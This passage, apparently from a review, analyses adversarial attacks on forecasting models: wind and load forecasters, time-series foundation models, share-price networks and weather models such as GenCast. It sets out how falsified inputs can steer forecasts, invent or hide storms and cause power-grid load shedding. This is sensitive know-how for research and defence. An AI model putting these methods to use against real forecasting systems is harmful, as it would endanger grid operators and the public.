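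Heinrich and colleagues provided much better evidence by training the same CNN on attacked maps. The untargeted attack then raised its error only from 6.22 to 7.77 per cent of capacity. The architecture and the number of inputs had not changed, so neither is enough to make a forecaster fragile. The large input gave the attacker an opportunity, but the weights the CNN learned in ordinary training determined how much damage the attack could do.

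### The LSTM and the physical limit

The attack raised the LSTM's error by 2.4 points, well within the 10-point limit. This does not prove that its forecasts moved by only 2.4 points, since a forecast can move without its error growing by the same amount. Write $e$ for the clean forecast's error over the eight hours and $d$ for the movement that the attack caused. Then

$$\|e+d\|^2=\|e\|^2+\|d\|^2+2\,e\cdot d$$

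The last term is negative only if the attack pushed the forecasts in the opposite direction to their existing errors. If the model is nearly linear, an attacker who wants the largest error has no reason to do that. If the term is not negative, the forecasts moved by at most $\sqrt{15.30^2-12.90^2}$, or 8.2 points, on average. The LSTM's forecasts therefore moved by between 2.4 and 8.2 points on average, and even 8.2 points is physically plausible.

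These are averages, so the attack may have moved some forecasts by more than 10 points. The limit is also approximate for the LSTM, because the Australian farms may use turbines with a different power curve.

The LSTM's smaller response may have come partly from its inputs. Past output predicts the next hour or two well, so the wind speeds add less to the forecast. A wind prediction for one site is also less reliable than an average over a whole country, and a model that minimises squared error gives less weight to an unreliable input. If the inputs did make the LSTM more stable, a CNN with the same 20 inputs might have been just as stable.

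### Large shifts from a few inputs

An LSTM with a short input can still fail badly. In *Adversarial false data injection attacks on deep learning-based short-term wind speed forecasting*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2023) attacked a network with two LSTM layers and an attention layer, which gives more weight to the most relevant parts of the input. Its only input was the wind speed over the past four hours. The table gives the average change in the forecast when the attacker could alter each input value by up to 1, 5 or 10 per cent, based on 100 random test samples for each model.

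| Forecast | 1% budget | 5% budget | 10% budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour ahead | 13% | 66% | 98% |
| 2 hours ahead | 16% | 76% | 137% |
| 3 hours ahead | 36% | 114% | 189% |

Yang and colleagues used particle swarm optimisation, a trial-and-error search that needs no gradients. The search sometimes found almost no damaging changes, so a better attack might have moved the forecasts further.

Mixed signs can do this with only two inputs. Suppose a forecaster draws a straight line through the last two hourly readings and extends it three hours ahead:

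$$\hat y_{t+3}=x_t+3(x_t-x_{t-1})=4x_t-3x_{t-1}$$

The weights add up to 1, so a steady wind produces a steady forecast, but their absolute values add up to 7. If both readings are 4 metres per second, the forecast is 4. An attacker who changes the readings by 5 per cent, to 4.2 and 3.8, raises the forecast by 35 per cent, to 5.4. For a forecast one hour ahead, the absolute weights add up to only 3, and the same change raises the forecast by 15 per cent.

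Yang's network is more complicated than this, and its forecasts moved further, with larger changes at longer horizons. Zhang and colleagues usually found the opposite for foundation models. However, their RED scores are relative to the clean error, whereas Yang and colleagues measured the change relative to the forecast.

### High winds

Yang and colleagues conclude that their attack has the greatest effect in high winds. It shifted their one-hour-ahead forecasts by an average of 1.4 metres per second in the winter sample, where the wind averaged 2.7 metres per second, and by 3.0 in the summer sample, where it averaged 6.5.

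The budget explains most of this difference, as they partly acknowledge. A 5 per cent limit allows a change of 0.1 metres per second in a wind of 2, and 0.5 in a wind of 10. Dividing each season's average shift by its average wind speed gives 46 to 53 per cent for forecasts one hour ahead, 62 to 73 per cent for two hours and 83 to 99 per cent for three. Within each horizon, the proportion does not rise consistently with wind speed. The network was therefore no more sensitive in strong winds, and the effect might largely disappear under a fixed budget like Heinrich's. The seasonal figures also seem to come from only two days per season and horizon, which is too few to be conclusive.

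Yang and colleagues add that wind power grows with the cube of wind speed, so a small error in wind speed becomes a larger error in power. A 5 per cent rise in speed means about 16 per cent more power. But this applies only below a turbine's rated speed. Above it, output stays level until the turbine shuts down or throttles back in a storm. Wind power forecasts should therefore be most sensitive to such errors at moderate speeds, where the power curve is steepest.

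### Several architectures on the same data

To isolate the effect of architecture, researchers have to attack several models on the same data. Mode and Hoque did this in 2020, using almost four years of electricity readings from one household. Their CNN, LSTM and gated recurrent unit (GRU) each forecast the household's power use from seven variables over 14 hours, or 98 numbers. The attack budget was 0.2.

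| Attack | CNN: rise in RMSE | LSTM: rise in RMSE | GRU: rise in RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 19.9% | 12.3% | 11.0% |
| Basic iterative method, 200 steps | 25.9% | 22.9% | 21.7% |

The CNN was the most sensitive model under both attacks, but the stronger attack reduced its gap to the LSTM from 7.6 points to 3.0. Mode and Hoque give only one figure for each model and attack, so chance differences in training could account for a gap of that size. Some individual hours had much larger errors than the averages. In one, the iterative attack cut the CNN's forecast from 2.10 kilowatts to 0.37.

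Krishan and colleagues later attacked an LSTM on data from the same household, with the same nominal budget of 0.2. FGSM raised its RMSE by 298 per cent, and the basic iterative method raised it by 394 per cent. The gap between these results and those for Mode and Hoque's LSTM is far larger than the gap between Mode and Hoque's LSTM and their CNN. Krishan and colleagues forecast daily averages instead of hourly values, and their model looked back only one day. They also scaled the data to run from 0 to 1, so a budget of 0.2 was a fifth of the full range and more than twice the clean RMSE of 0.076. Between budgets of 0.05 and 0.25, each extra unit of FGSM budget added about 1.3 units of error, only slightly more than if the model had simply averaged its inputs. The large percentage rise therefore mostly reflects a generous budget and a small clean error.

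Krishan and colleagues' hard-disk experiment, also on an LSTM, shows how data scaling can make a model look robust. Budgets of 0.05 to 0.2 raised the error by less than 5 per cent, and they called the model inherently robust to budgets that small. But they had scaled these data from 0 to 255, so 0.2 was less than a thousandth of the range. Relative to the range of the data, the hard-disk model was more vulnerable than the household model. The iterative attack raised its error by 405 per cent at a budget of 11, or 4.3 per cent of the range, while a budget of 5 per cent of the range raised the household model's error by only 68 per cent.

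In 2026, Su and colleagues made a broader comparison using data from an electricity transformer, electricity consumption and road traffic. They attacked FreTS, which applies fully connected layers to frequencies, the recurrent SegRNN, the convolutional TimesNet and the attention-based iTransformer. Each model read 96 time steps and forecast the next 96. The attacker could change every value by up to 10 per cent, but had to give each reading the same false value in every window that contained it. The table shows the percentage rise in mean squared error under FGSM and under Su's iterative attack, which combines gradients from overlapping windows.

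| Data and attack | FreTS | SegRNN | TimesNet (CNN) | iTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transformer, FGSM | 7.1 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 4.6 |
| Electricity transformer, Su's attack | 10.5 | 10.6 | 13.8 | 8.1 |
| Electricity consumption, FGSM | 8.8 | 8.3 | 6.6 | 8.7 |
| Electricity consumption, Su's attack | 15.5 | 14.8 | 24.2 | 55.6 |
| Traffic, FGSM | 4.8 | 0.3 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| Traffic, Su's attack | 8.5 | 4.0 | 15.5 | 11.4 |

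The models do not keep the same full ranking across these rows. Under Su's attack, iTransformer's error rose by the smallest percentage on the transformer readings and by far the largest on electricity consumption. Yet its error on electricity consumption under attack, 0.240, was still lower than TimesNet's error without any attack, 0.259.

Su's attack raised the convolutional model's error more than the recurrent model's on all three datasets, but FGSM did the reverse on two of them. The FGSM figures are probably less reliable, because Su and colleagues made FGSM consistent by randomly picking one of its conflicting changes for each reading, which severely weakened it. On the traffic data, FGSM raised TimesNet's error by 86 per cent without the consistency rule and by only 3.8 per cent with it.

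These experiments also give little support to the idea that more inputs always make a model more vulnerable. In their standard versions, the three datasets contain 7, 321 and 862 parallel series. Su's attack raised the average error across the four models by 10.9, 25.7 and 9.5 per cent respectively, so the dataset with the most series had the smallest rise. When Su and colleagues lengthened SegRNN's input window from 48 to 120 steps on the transformer readings, the error under attack fell. They think the extra context made the forecasts more stable. But they plotted the total error under attack, which would also fall if longer windows improved the clean forecasts.

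Mode and Hoque's results and Su's attack both suggest that CNNs are somewhat more vulnerable than recurrent networks on the same data. Under the strongest attack in each study, the convolutional model's percentage rise in error was 1.1 to 4 times the recurrent model's (the LSTM in Mode and Hoque's case). In the wind study, the CNN's rise was about 42 times the LSTM's. Architecture may have contributed to that gap, but the same-data comparisons don't suggest it was the main cause. A direct test would train a CNN and an LSTM on the same weather maps, then repeat the attacks with coarser maps and more training data.

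## How closely can other forecasters be steered?

Attackers could make the German wind model forecast almost any curve they chose, but they couldn't get the wind farm models to match any target curve closely. Most of the evidence on other forecasters dates from 2025. Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, attacking six time-series foundation models on eight datasets.

### Six pretrained forecasters

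TimesFM and TimeMoE build a forecast piece by piece, feeding each piece back in as input, while UniTS and Moirai return the whole forecast at once. TimeMoE sends each input through only a few of its many subnetworks. The other two models, Chronos and TabPFN-TS, sort readings into bins before processing them. A tiny change to a reading usually leaves it in the same bin, so PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Zhang and colleagues therefore attacked these two only with black-box methods.

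The data cover road traffic, web operations, electricity consumption, an electricity transformer, retail sales, weather, solar power and US births. Each model read 128 values and forecast the next 8 to 48. PGD took 300 steps of size 0.05. The attacker could alter the most recent 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of the readings, with the budget setting $\epsilon$ at 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. The published scores are averages over all 16 combinations.

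The actual limit on the change to each reading was $\epsilon$ times the variance of the input, which is an odd choice because variance is in squared units. For a series with a standard deviation of 3, setting $\epsilon$ to 0.5 allows changes of up to 4.5, or 1.5 standard deviations. If the same series is expressed in a unit ten times as large, the same setting allows only 0.15 standard deviations. Unless the series were first put on a common scale, the limit allowed far larger changes in some datasets than in others, relative to their standard deviations.

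Zhang and colleagues created the targets by flipping, halving or doubling the clean forecast, making it drift upwards at one of two rates, or shifting only its first or last quarter or half. The table gives RED under PGD, as a range across datasets for untargeted attacks. For targeted attacks, RED is the share of the distance to the target that the attack closed, and it is negative if the forecast ended up further from the target.

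| Model | Untargeted | Flip | Halve | Double | Drift (slow, fast) | Local offsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 14.6 to 48.8 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78, 0.80 | 0.27 to 0.47 |
| Moirai | 0.31 to 1.63 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60, 0.64 | 0.01 to 0.19 |
| UniTS | 0.06 to 1.46 | 0.45 | −0.76 | −0.01 | −0.17, 0.09 | −6.16 to −2.51 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 to 0.81 | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.15, 0.12 | −3.85 to −1.54 |

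### Damage and control

Untargeted damage is a poor guide to how well an attacker can steer a model. Averaged over the datasets, the untargeted RED was 33 for TimesFM and 0.9 for Moirai, a 36-fold difference. But attacks meant to halve the forecast moved TimesFM's forecasts 70 per cent of the way to that target and Moirai's 60 per cent. Untargeted tests alone would therefore badly underestimate Moirai's weakness.

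The untargeted attacks also made TimesFM's forecasts absurdly wrong. On the retail data, multiplying the average scores gives an error of very roughly 37 times average actual sales. If the clean forecast was accurate, a perfectly doubled forecast has an error about equal to the size of the series, and a perfectly flipped one has an error about twice that size. The targeted attacks therefore aimed for much less error than the untargeted ones caused, and a busy manager might well accept a doubled sales forecast.

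A lower targeted score can go with a much larger change in the forecast, because the targets lie at different distances from the original forecast. A flipped forecast is twice the original's size away, and a halved one is half its size away. To close 58 per cent of the distance to the flipped forecast, the attack had to move TimesFM's forecasts by at least 1.16 times their own size, on average. Closing 70 per cent of the distance to the halved forecast takes a movement of only 0.35 times the original's size.

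UniTS appeared robust under untargeted attack, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its training on several tasks. Yet the flipping attack moved its forecasts 45 per cent of the way to the flipped target, a distance of about 0.9 times their own size. The untargeted results imply smaller movements, because a forecast cannot move further than its error before the attack plus its error afterwards. On the traffic, weather and births data, those two errors add up to 0.16 or less. Applying the same limit to all eight datasets gives an average flipping score of at most about 0.40, below the reported 0.45. This calculation is rough because it combines published averages, but it suggests that untargeted PGD missed some much larger movements. One possible cause is that the untargeted attacks measured distance from the clean forecast, where the gradient vanishes.

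TimeMoE's low scores need similar caution. Zhang and colleagues suspect that switching between subnetworks disrupts the gradient that PGD follows, and a black-box search did steer the model further than PGD towards every whole-curve target.

With half the readings open to attack, lengthening the models' input from 128 to 512 values increased the error under PGD more than sevenfold. The attacker could then change 256 readings instead of 64, so the experiment does not separate the effect of a longer history from that of greater access. Larger versions of a model were also generally more vulnerable to PGD, perhaps because they offer more directions to exploit.

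### Why local targets are harder

To shift part of a forecast, an attacker has to change some values without changing the rest. Zhang and colleagues think this is difficult because the models smooth over their context and link neighbouring time steps. The two-hour forecaster behaves similarly, since its two outputs are three times as easy to move together as to move apart.

An extreme case makes the problem clearer. Suppose an attack can only raise or lower the whole forecast by the same amount $c$. It can hit a target that is 1 unit higher throughout. If the target is 1 unit higher only in the last quarter, the mean squared distance to it is

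$$\tfrac14(1-c)^2+\tfrac34c^2$$

The average squared distance is smallest at $c=0.25$, where it has fallen from 0.25 to 0.19. But the average absolute distance has risen from 0.25 to 0.375, because three quarters of the forecast has moved away from a target it was already on. The RED scores use absolute distance, so this attack would score −0.5 even though it minimized the squared distance.

That mismatch can't explain the worst results. If an attack never increases the squared distance, RED cannot fall below −1 for a constant offset over a quarter of the forecast, or below −0.41 for one over half of it. For an offset of one unit, the average absolute distance starts at 0.25 or 0.5, and it can never exceed the root mean square distance, which starts at 0.5 or 0.71. UniTS averaged a RED of about −6 for the quarter and −2.6 for the half, so PGD must often have finished further from the target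 than it started, even in squared distance.

The scores also suggest that the search failed. UniTS's forecast ended 7.2 times as far from the target as it began when the offset covered the last quarter, and 3.6 times as far when the offset covered the last half. The starting distance is twice as large in the second case, so the final distances were almost the same. PGD seems to have left a similar amount of error whatever the target was. A real attacker would keep the best input found, or leave the data unchanged, and so would never score below zero.

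TimesFM and Moirai provide better evidence that local control is difficult, because their scores for local targets were positive but clearly lower than for whole-curve targets. Attacks on TimesFM closed 27 to 29 per cent of the distance to the target when the target offset a quarter of the forecast, and 43 to 47 per cent when it offset half. Whether the offset came at the beginning or the end made little difference.

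### What a larger budget adds

Zhang and colleagues found that untargeted error kept rising with the budget, while targeted success levelled off and sometimes fell. The two-hour example reproduces this pattern with the target (0.9, 0.3):

| Budget | Untargeted: RMSE against the truth | Targeted: share of distance closed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 33% |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 67% |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 100% |
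| 0.4 | 1.25 | 100% |

An untargeted attacker can always push the forecast further, but a targeted attacker has nothing left to gain once the forecast reaches the target curve. That does not explain why success falls at larger budgets. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one does, so the best possible attack cannot get worse, but a method that overshoots the target can. With a budget of 0.4, for example, FGSM would produce (1.0, 0.2), which lies beyond the target, and its score would drop back to 67 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also suggest oversteering as the reason for the fall.

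### Adding frequencies to the loss

Feng and colleagues tried to steer forecasts more precisely by changing the loss. Their Fre-CW method describes a curve in two ways, first as a list of values over time and then as a sum of waves of different frequencies, which a discrete Fourier transform calculates. The attack minimises

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{freq}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{time}}$$

The time term is the same loss that the attack uses when it leaves out frequencies. In the published algorithm, the frequency term compares the frequencies of the altered input with those of the original, and those of the attacked forecast with those of the target. Feng and colleagues reason that forecasters concentrate on slow patterns and neglect fast ones, so an attacker can exploit the fast ones. They use absolute differences for the frequencies because the slow waves are so much larger that they would dominate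 if the differences were squared.

The attacks were run on PatchTST, a transformer, and DLinear, a simple linear model, each of which forecast 96 steps. Each attack had a budget of 0.25 on normalised data and up to 100 optimisation steps, with $\alpha$ chosen from four values. The table gives the average absolute distance between PatchTST's forecast and the target.

| Data | No attack | PGD | Without frequency term | Fre-CW | Share closed by Fre-CW |
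|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer 1, hourly | 0.420 | 0.357 | 0.349 | 0.340 | 19% |
| Transformer 2, hourly | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.263 | 0.250 | 30% |
| Transformer 1, every 15 minutes | 0.358 | 0.262 | 0.210 | 0.198 | 45% |
| Transformer 2, every 15 minutes | 0.280 | 0.221 | 0.185 | 0.169 | 40% |
| Weather | 0.216 | 0.125 | 0.093 | 0.086 | 60% |
| Electricity consumption | 0.247 | 0.185 | 0.164 | 0.154 | 38% |

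Fre-CW closed 22 to 46 per cent of the distance on DLinear, so the transformer was not consistently easier or harder to steer than the linear model. On both models, the frequency term added at most 6 percentage points to the share of the distance closed, and changing the optimiser usually had a larger effect.

The DLinear results cast doubt on both improvements. DLinear is a linear model, so the squared distance to a target has no false minima, and PGD with suitably small steps should get very close to the lowest squared error the budget allows. No other method with the same budget could then do noticeably better. Yet PGD had a higher squared error than Fre-CW on all six datasets, and on electricity consumption even the single-step FGSM beat it, with 0.101 against 0.110. The PGD baseline was probably badly tuned. The frequency term can't lower the best possible squared error of a linear model,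 so part of its benefit may come from giving more weight to the target and less to keeping the perturbation small.

### One place on a weather map

Local control matters especially in weather forecasting, where an attacker might want a false forecast of rain over one farming region and no change elsewhere. *FABLE* tests such attacks on two models. CLCRN forecasts daily temperature or rainfall at 1,320 points in North America for 12 days, and an adapted version of FourCastNet forecasts temperature or solar radiation at 2,048 points around the world for three days. Each temperature target was the original forecast raised or lowered by 9 to 10 degrees at a chosen place and time, with smaller changes at neighbouring time steps and, in the global data, neighbouring places.

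The FABLE method alters the wavelet components of the data instead of the readings themselves. In the simplest case, a wavelet transform replaces two neighbouring readings with their scaled sum and difference:

$$C^L=\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2},\qquad C^H=\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}$$

Changing only $C^H$ might turn readings of 10 and 12 into 9.5 and 12.5 without changing their average. Applying the transform across time, latitude and longitude yields eight components, from broad averages to the finest detail. FABLE does not change the broad averages and penalises changes to fine detail least, so the altered map keeps its large-scale pattern.

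The next table compares it with the PGD attack that Heinrich and colleagues used, and with an attack that uses the Adam optimiser. Errors are sums of absolute differences from the target on standardised data.

| Forecast | At the target: PGD | Adam | FABLE | Elsewhere: PGD | Adam | FABLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, North America | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 9.7 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| Rainfall, North America | 63.0 | 63.0 | 69.4 | 144.0 | 146.8 | 60.9 |
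| Temperature, global | 0.69 | 0.63 | 3.05 | 36.6 | 14.5 | 21.6 |
| Solar radiation, global | 1.62 | 1.52 | 3.87 | 84.5 | 40.4 | 34.1 |

*FABLE* presents its method as consistently better at leaving forecasts for other places unchanged, but the Adam attack did this better on global temperature. PGD's side effects were also smaller than its error of 36.6 suggests, because the global temperature forecast contains about 24,600 values and the error comes to about 0.03 degrees for each.

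For temperature and solar radiation, all three methods could change the forecast at one place with little effect elsewhere. At the global temperature targets, PGD had an error of 0.69, compared with 37.6 for the best random noise. PGD's local control was much better here than on the foundation models. A weather model has separate inputs for each place, whereas every value in an ordinary forecast depends on the same short series. The search was also more careful, with 1,000 to 2,000 small steps.

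For rainfall, however, FABLE steered the forecast no better than random noise did. The error at the target was 69.4 with FABLE and 69.0 with noise. Even PGD only reduced it to 63.0. Many of these targets were extreme, reaching as high as the heaviest rain in the dataset.

A larger budget brought the forecast closer to the target but caused more error elsewhere. *FABLE* settles on 2.5 standard deviations as a compromise.

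### Directions instead of curves

Many attackers would be content with a forecast that is too high or too low, whatever its exact shape. Such attacks are semi-targeted. They have a longer history than attacks with a full target curve, and Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, provided an early general method. Their forecasters return a probability distribution for the future instead of a single curve. The attacker picks one statistic $\chi$ of the future values $y$, such as electricity consumption in a certain hour, and minimises

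$$\|\delta\|+c\,\phi\big(\mathbb E[\chi(y)],\,t\big)$$

where $\phi$ measures the distance between the expected statistic and the desired value $t$. A high $t$ gives an overestimate and a low one an underestimate. The attacker tries several weights $c$ and keeps one for which the perturbation is within the budget. Because $t$ fixes only one number, the rest of the forecast can take any shape.

The difficulty lies in the gradient. The model draws a random value for each future step and feeds it back in, so nobody can calculate the expectation exactly, and the attacker has to estimate it from samples. Dang-Nhu and colleagues compared two ways of doing this. The score-function method multiplies each sampled statistic by the gradient of that sample's log-probability. The reparametrisation method writes each sample as

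$$y_i=\mu_i+\eta_i\sigma_i$$

where the model supplies the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$, and $\eta_i$ is random noise that does not depend on the input. With the noise held fixed, the attacker can differentiate each sample directly.

Suppose a one-step model forecasts $2x+\eta$, where $\eta$ is standard normal noise. The true gradient of the expected forecast is 2, and reparametrisation gives exactly 2 for every sample. At $x=1$, the score-function method gives $4\eta+2\eta^2$, which averages 2 but has a standard deviation of 4.9. Even with 100 samples, its estimate would typically be off by about 0.5. Dang-Nhu and colleagues also found that reparametrisation worked better in experiments on stock trading and electricity consumption.

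Govindarajulu and colleagues at Bosch studied directional attacks in 2023 and argued that an attack with a specific aim is more effective than one that merely degrades the forecast. They also noted that researchers had not yet explored the vulnerability of forecasting models in much depth.

### The slope of a share price

Luszczynski measured how much attacks increased forecast error and how well they steered forecasts, using the same model and the same limit on input changes, so the two results can be compared directly. He trained N-HiTS, a network that combines forecasts made at several time scales, on ten years of daily prices for 360 large American companies. The model reads 100 days of prices and forecasts the next 20. For the attacks, he joined overlapping forecasts into a 200-day curve for each of 72 other companies, and allowed each price to change by up to 2 per cent of the company's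 median price.

| Attack | Mean absolute error | Slope between endpoints | Slope of best-fit line |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.15 | 0.034 | 0.022 |
| Untargeted, iterative | 3.38 | 0.035 | 0.024 |
| Target curve above the actual price | 2.49 | 0.037 | 0.020 |
| Endpoint slope, up | 2.26 | 0.068 | 0.028 |
| Endpoint slope, down | 2.23 | −0.000 | 0.018 |
| Best-fit slope, up | 2.49 | 0.054 | 0.050 |
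| Best-fit slope, down | 2.71 | 0.016 | −0.005 |

The untargeted attack raised the error by 57 per cent but barely changed the slope, whereas the upward endpoint attack doubled the slope and raised the error by only 5 per cent. Over 200 days, the endpoint attack turned a predicted gain of about $6.70 into one of about $13.50. A bank that monitored only its average forecast error would hardly notice this attack, but an investor who bought shares because of the predicted trend would be misled. The attack that aimed at a curve above the actual price barely changed the trend, as Luszczynski had expected.

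Downward attacks were less effective. They only flattened the forecast's average rise or turned it into a very slight fall.

Slope attacks also show no sign of the levelling-off that Zhang and colleagues saw with target curves. A budget of 0.5 per cent raised the endpoint slope by 30 per cent, and a budget of 4 per cent raised it by 165 per cent. Each extra half point of budget added less than the one before, but the attack had no target curve to reach and so no point at which it was complete. These results come from a single model in an undergraduate research project, and it would be useful to repeat them on other models.

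### Inventing and hiding extreme weather

GenCast, Google's weather model, is much harder to attack with ordinary methods. It is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes it in 40 steps, guided by the two latest states of the atmosphere. Each forecast is an input to the next. To change the forecast for two days ahead, an attacker would have to compute a gradient through four rounds of 40 steps, and the result would depend on the random starting noise.

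*Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* avoids this problem by computing the gradient through a shortened version of the model, with two noise-removal steps per round, one from heavy noise and one from light noise. The attack draws fresh noise in each of its 50 iterations, so the perturbation has to work for many random starts. Replacing the two-step shortcut with the single noise level used in training reduced the effect on wind speed to 59 per cent of its original size and on rainfall to 34 per cent.

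The attacker tries to push the forecast in a chosen direction. To make the model forecast a false storm over London, for example, the attack maximises the lowest wind speed among the grid points around the city. The experiments covered 100 populated places at random times in 2022. The perturbation had to average zero for each weather variable, and its standard deviation could be at most 0.25 per cent of the background error's standard deviation. The background error is the gap between a short-range forecast and the state that meteorologists settle on after adding new observations.

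On average, a budget of about 0.08 per cent was enough to push wind speed and temperature past the threshold for extreme weather, and less than 0.05 per cent was enough for rainfall. The full budget added 30.7 metres per second to the wind, 24.6 degrees to the temperature or 221 millimetres to 12 hours of rain. An attacker would probably make much smaller changes, because a forecast 25 degrees too warm would look suspicious.

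The same method can hide real events. It removed the rain that GenCast had correctly predicted for Cyclone Amphan in 2020, leaving a plausible forecast in which the storm weakened over the sea. For Hurricane Katrina, it diverted the predicted track away from New Orleans by lowering the predicted wind at the actual landfall site and raising it at another location.

The attack on the forecast of the 2006 European heat wave changed the temperature more than intended. Its aim was simply to lower the temperature in one region, but the attacked forecast showed only 5 to 10 degrees around the North Sea, and the heat also disappeared from neighbouring areas outside the target. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* points out that an attacker could avoid the excessive cooling by specifying a desired temperature. Keeping the neighbouring areas unchanged would need another loss term, such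 as the one in the local weather targets.

### Why the results cannot be pooled

These results can't be converted into one figure for how easily forecasters can be steered, because the budgets do not measure the same thing. Heinrich and colleagues allowed changes of 0.15 standard deviations in predicted wind speed, while *FABLE* allows 2.5 standard deviations, which is about 53 degrees for global temperature. But the FABLE method changed the global temperature inputs by less than 0.01 standard deviations on average, or about 0.2 degrees, so its budget is a poor guide to how visible the attack was.

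The limit on the GenCast attacks also differs from the others, because it restricts the spread of the changes across the globe without capping any single value. It is set relative to the uncertainty in the data, not the natural variation of the weather. A two per cent move in a share price might be ordinary for one company on a given day and remarkable for another.

The studies differ just as much in how many values the attacker could change. The attacker could change eight wind speeds in the wind farm study, up to 128 readings in the foundation-model study, and two global weather states of more than five million values each in the GenCast study. A per-value budget limits the size of each change but not the number of changes, and many tiny changes can add up to a large one.

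The studies also measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues report a share of the distance to a target, while Feng and colleagues report the distance that remains. Luszczynski reports a slope, and *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* reports a change in degrees, millimetres or metres per second. A 25-degree shift in the desired direction has no equivalent RED, because the attacker never set a target value.

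## Which attack costs most when decisions rest on the forecast?

A grid operator who overestimates demand pays for unused power, but underestimating it can mean buying expensive emergency power or cutting off customers. RMSE gives equal weight to over- and underestimates of the same size, so ranking attacks by RMSE can give a different order from ranking them by the harm they do.

### Cheap errors and expensive ones

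Suppose the two-hour forecaster predicts electricity demand in gigawatts. A surplus costs the operator €20 per megawatt-hour, and a shortfall costs €100 per megawatt-hour. Actual demand is 0.55 gigawatts in both hours, and the attacker may again change each input by up to 0.1.

| Attack | Forecast (GW) | RMSE (GW) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.60, 0.60) | 0.05 | €2,000 |
| Untargeted | (0.90, 0.90) | 0.35 | €14,000 |
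| Semi-targeted, band 0.7 to 0.8 | (0.80, 0.80) | 0.25 | €10,000 |
| Semi-targeted, downwards | (0.30, 0.30) | 0.25 | €50,000 |
| Targeted at (0.9, 0.3) | (0.70, 0.50) | 0.11 | €8,000 |

Pushing the forecast down causes a smaller RMSE than the untargeted attack but costs the operator more than three times as much. The two semi-targeted attacks have the same RMSE, yet one costs five times as much as the other. For these forecasts, the downward attack costs more than the untargeted one whenever a unit of shortfall costs more than 1.4 times as much as a unit of surplus.

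This is consistent with the upper bound on untargeted attacks, because cost ranks these forecasts differently from RMSE. An attacker maximising cost within the same budget would choose the downward attack.

### Attacking the decision itself

Operations researchers often measure the harm from a wrong forecast as regret, the extra cost of acting on that forecast instead of on the truth. Let $w^*(\hat y)$ be the best decision if the forecast $\hat y$ were correct, and let $f(y,w)$ be the cost of decision $w$ when the true values are $y$. In this notation, the definition in *Gen-DFL* (2025) is

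$$\mathrm{Regret}(\hat y,y)=f\big(y,w^*(\hat y)\big)-f\big(y,w^*(y)\big)$$

Regret is zero whenever the forecast leads to the same decision as the true values would have, however wrong the forecast is. *Gen-DFL* notes that reducing prediction error does not necessarily improve decisions. Likewise, an attack that increases the error does not necessarily make decisions worse.

*On the Robustness of Decision-Focused Learning* (Farhat, 2023) compares two untargeted FGSM attacks with the same budgets, one designed to increase the prediction error and the other to increase the regret. The attacks differ only in the loss. In one of the tasks, a linear model predicts Irish electricity prices for the 48 half-hours of a day, and the decision is which half-hours to select within a capacity limit.

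Regret is hard to attack with gradients because a slight change in the forecast usually leaves the decision unchanged, so the gradient is zero until the decision suddenly switches. Farhat therefore replaced regret with smooth approximations that researchers had developed for training models on it. Attackers can also target other outcomes. The review *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (2023) describes an attack on renewable-energy forecasts that maximises economic cost and carbon emissions.

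### Load forecasts and power cuts

Chen and colleagues' 2019 load-forecasting study was an early attempt to trace the consequences of an attack. According to Chao, Ma and Zhang (2025), in *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration*, it showed that false weather data could cause costly dispatch mistakes and unintended load shedding (cutting off some customers to balance supply and demand). The 2019 study modelled a single point on the grid.

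In a follow-up, *Vulnerabilities of Power System Operations to Load Forecasting Data Injection Attacks* (2019), Chen, Tan and colleagues simulated whole power networks. A recurrent neural network forecast Swiss load a day ahead with an average error of 1.58 per cent. The attacker could alter only the temperature inputs and used a semi-targeted attack to push each forecast as far up or down as possible. Changes of at most 1 degree Fahrenheit moved the forecast by over 500 megawatts in some hours. With changes of up to 5 degrees, some errors exceeded 1,200 megawatts, while the load normally ranged from 6,500 to 9,500 megawatts.

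The simulated operator uses the forecast to decide which generators to switch on the next day, then adjusts their output to the actual load. If the running generators cannot meet that load, the operator has to shed some of it. Chen and colleagues ran 122 test days on a standard network with 14 nodes. With clean forecasts, the operator never shed load. An attacker who altered the forecast at a single node caused load shedding on more than 40 days, and the most powerful attack caused it on more than 100.

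The network's generators could supply over 1.5 times its yearly peak demand, but too few of the right ones were running. The operator kept a reserve of 3 per cent of forecast demand, or 240 megawatts for a forecast of 8,000 megawatts, so an under-forecast of 500 megawatts would exceed the reserve. An equally large over-forecast would mostly mean paying for generators that the network did not need, although a false forecast at one node can also overload nearby lines.

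Chen and colleagues write that the attacker would ideally maximize the operator's real-time costs, including the cost of load shedding. That problem is very hard to solve exactly, so their attacker instead picks a node near lines or generators that are close to their limits, tries an upward and a downward attack there, and keeps the one more likely to change the generation schedule. The search stops as soon as the schedule changes, so it finds a harmful attack but not necessarily the most expensive one.

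### When untargeted attacks are expensive

Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Energy Storage Facility*, estimated how much an untargeted attack raises the cost of generating electricity. They used PGD to alter the past loads and temperatures fed to a recurrent network, pushing its forecasts as far as possible from the actual load. In a simulation based on data from Texas, a 5 per cent attack raised generation costs over a quarter of a year by about 17 per cent, or by 23 per cent when renewable sources supplied over 40 per cent of the power. These figures are rough because the simulation left out transmission-line limits.

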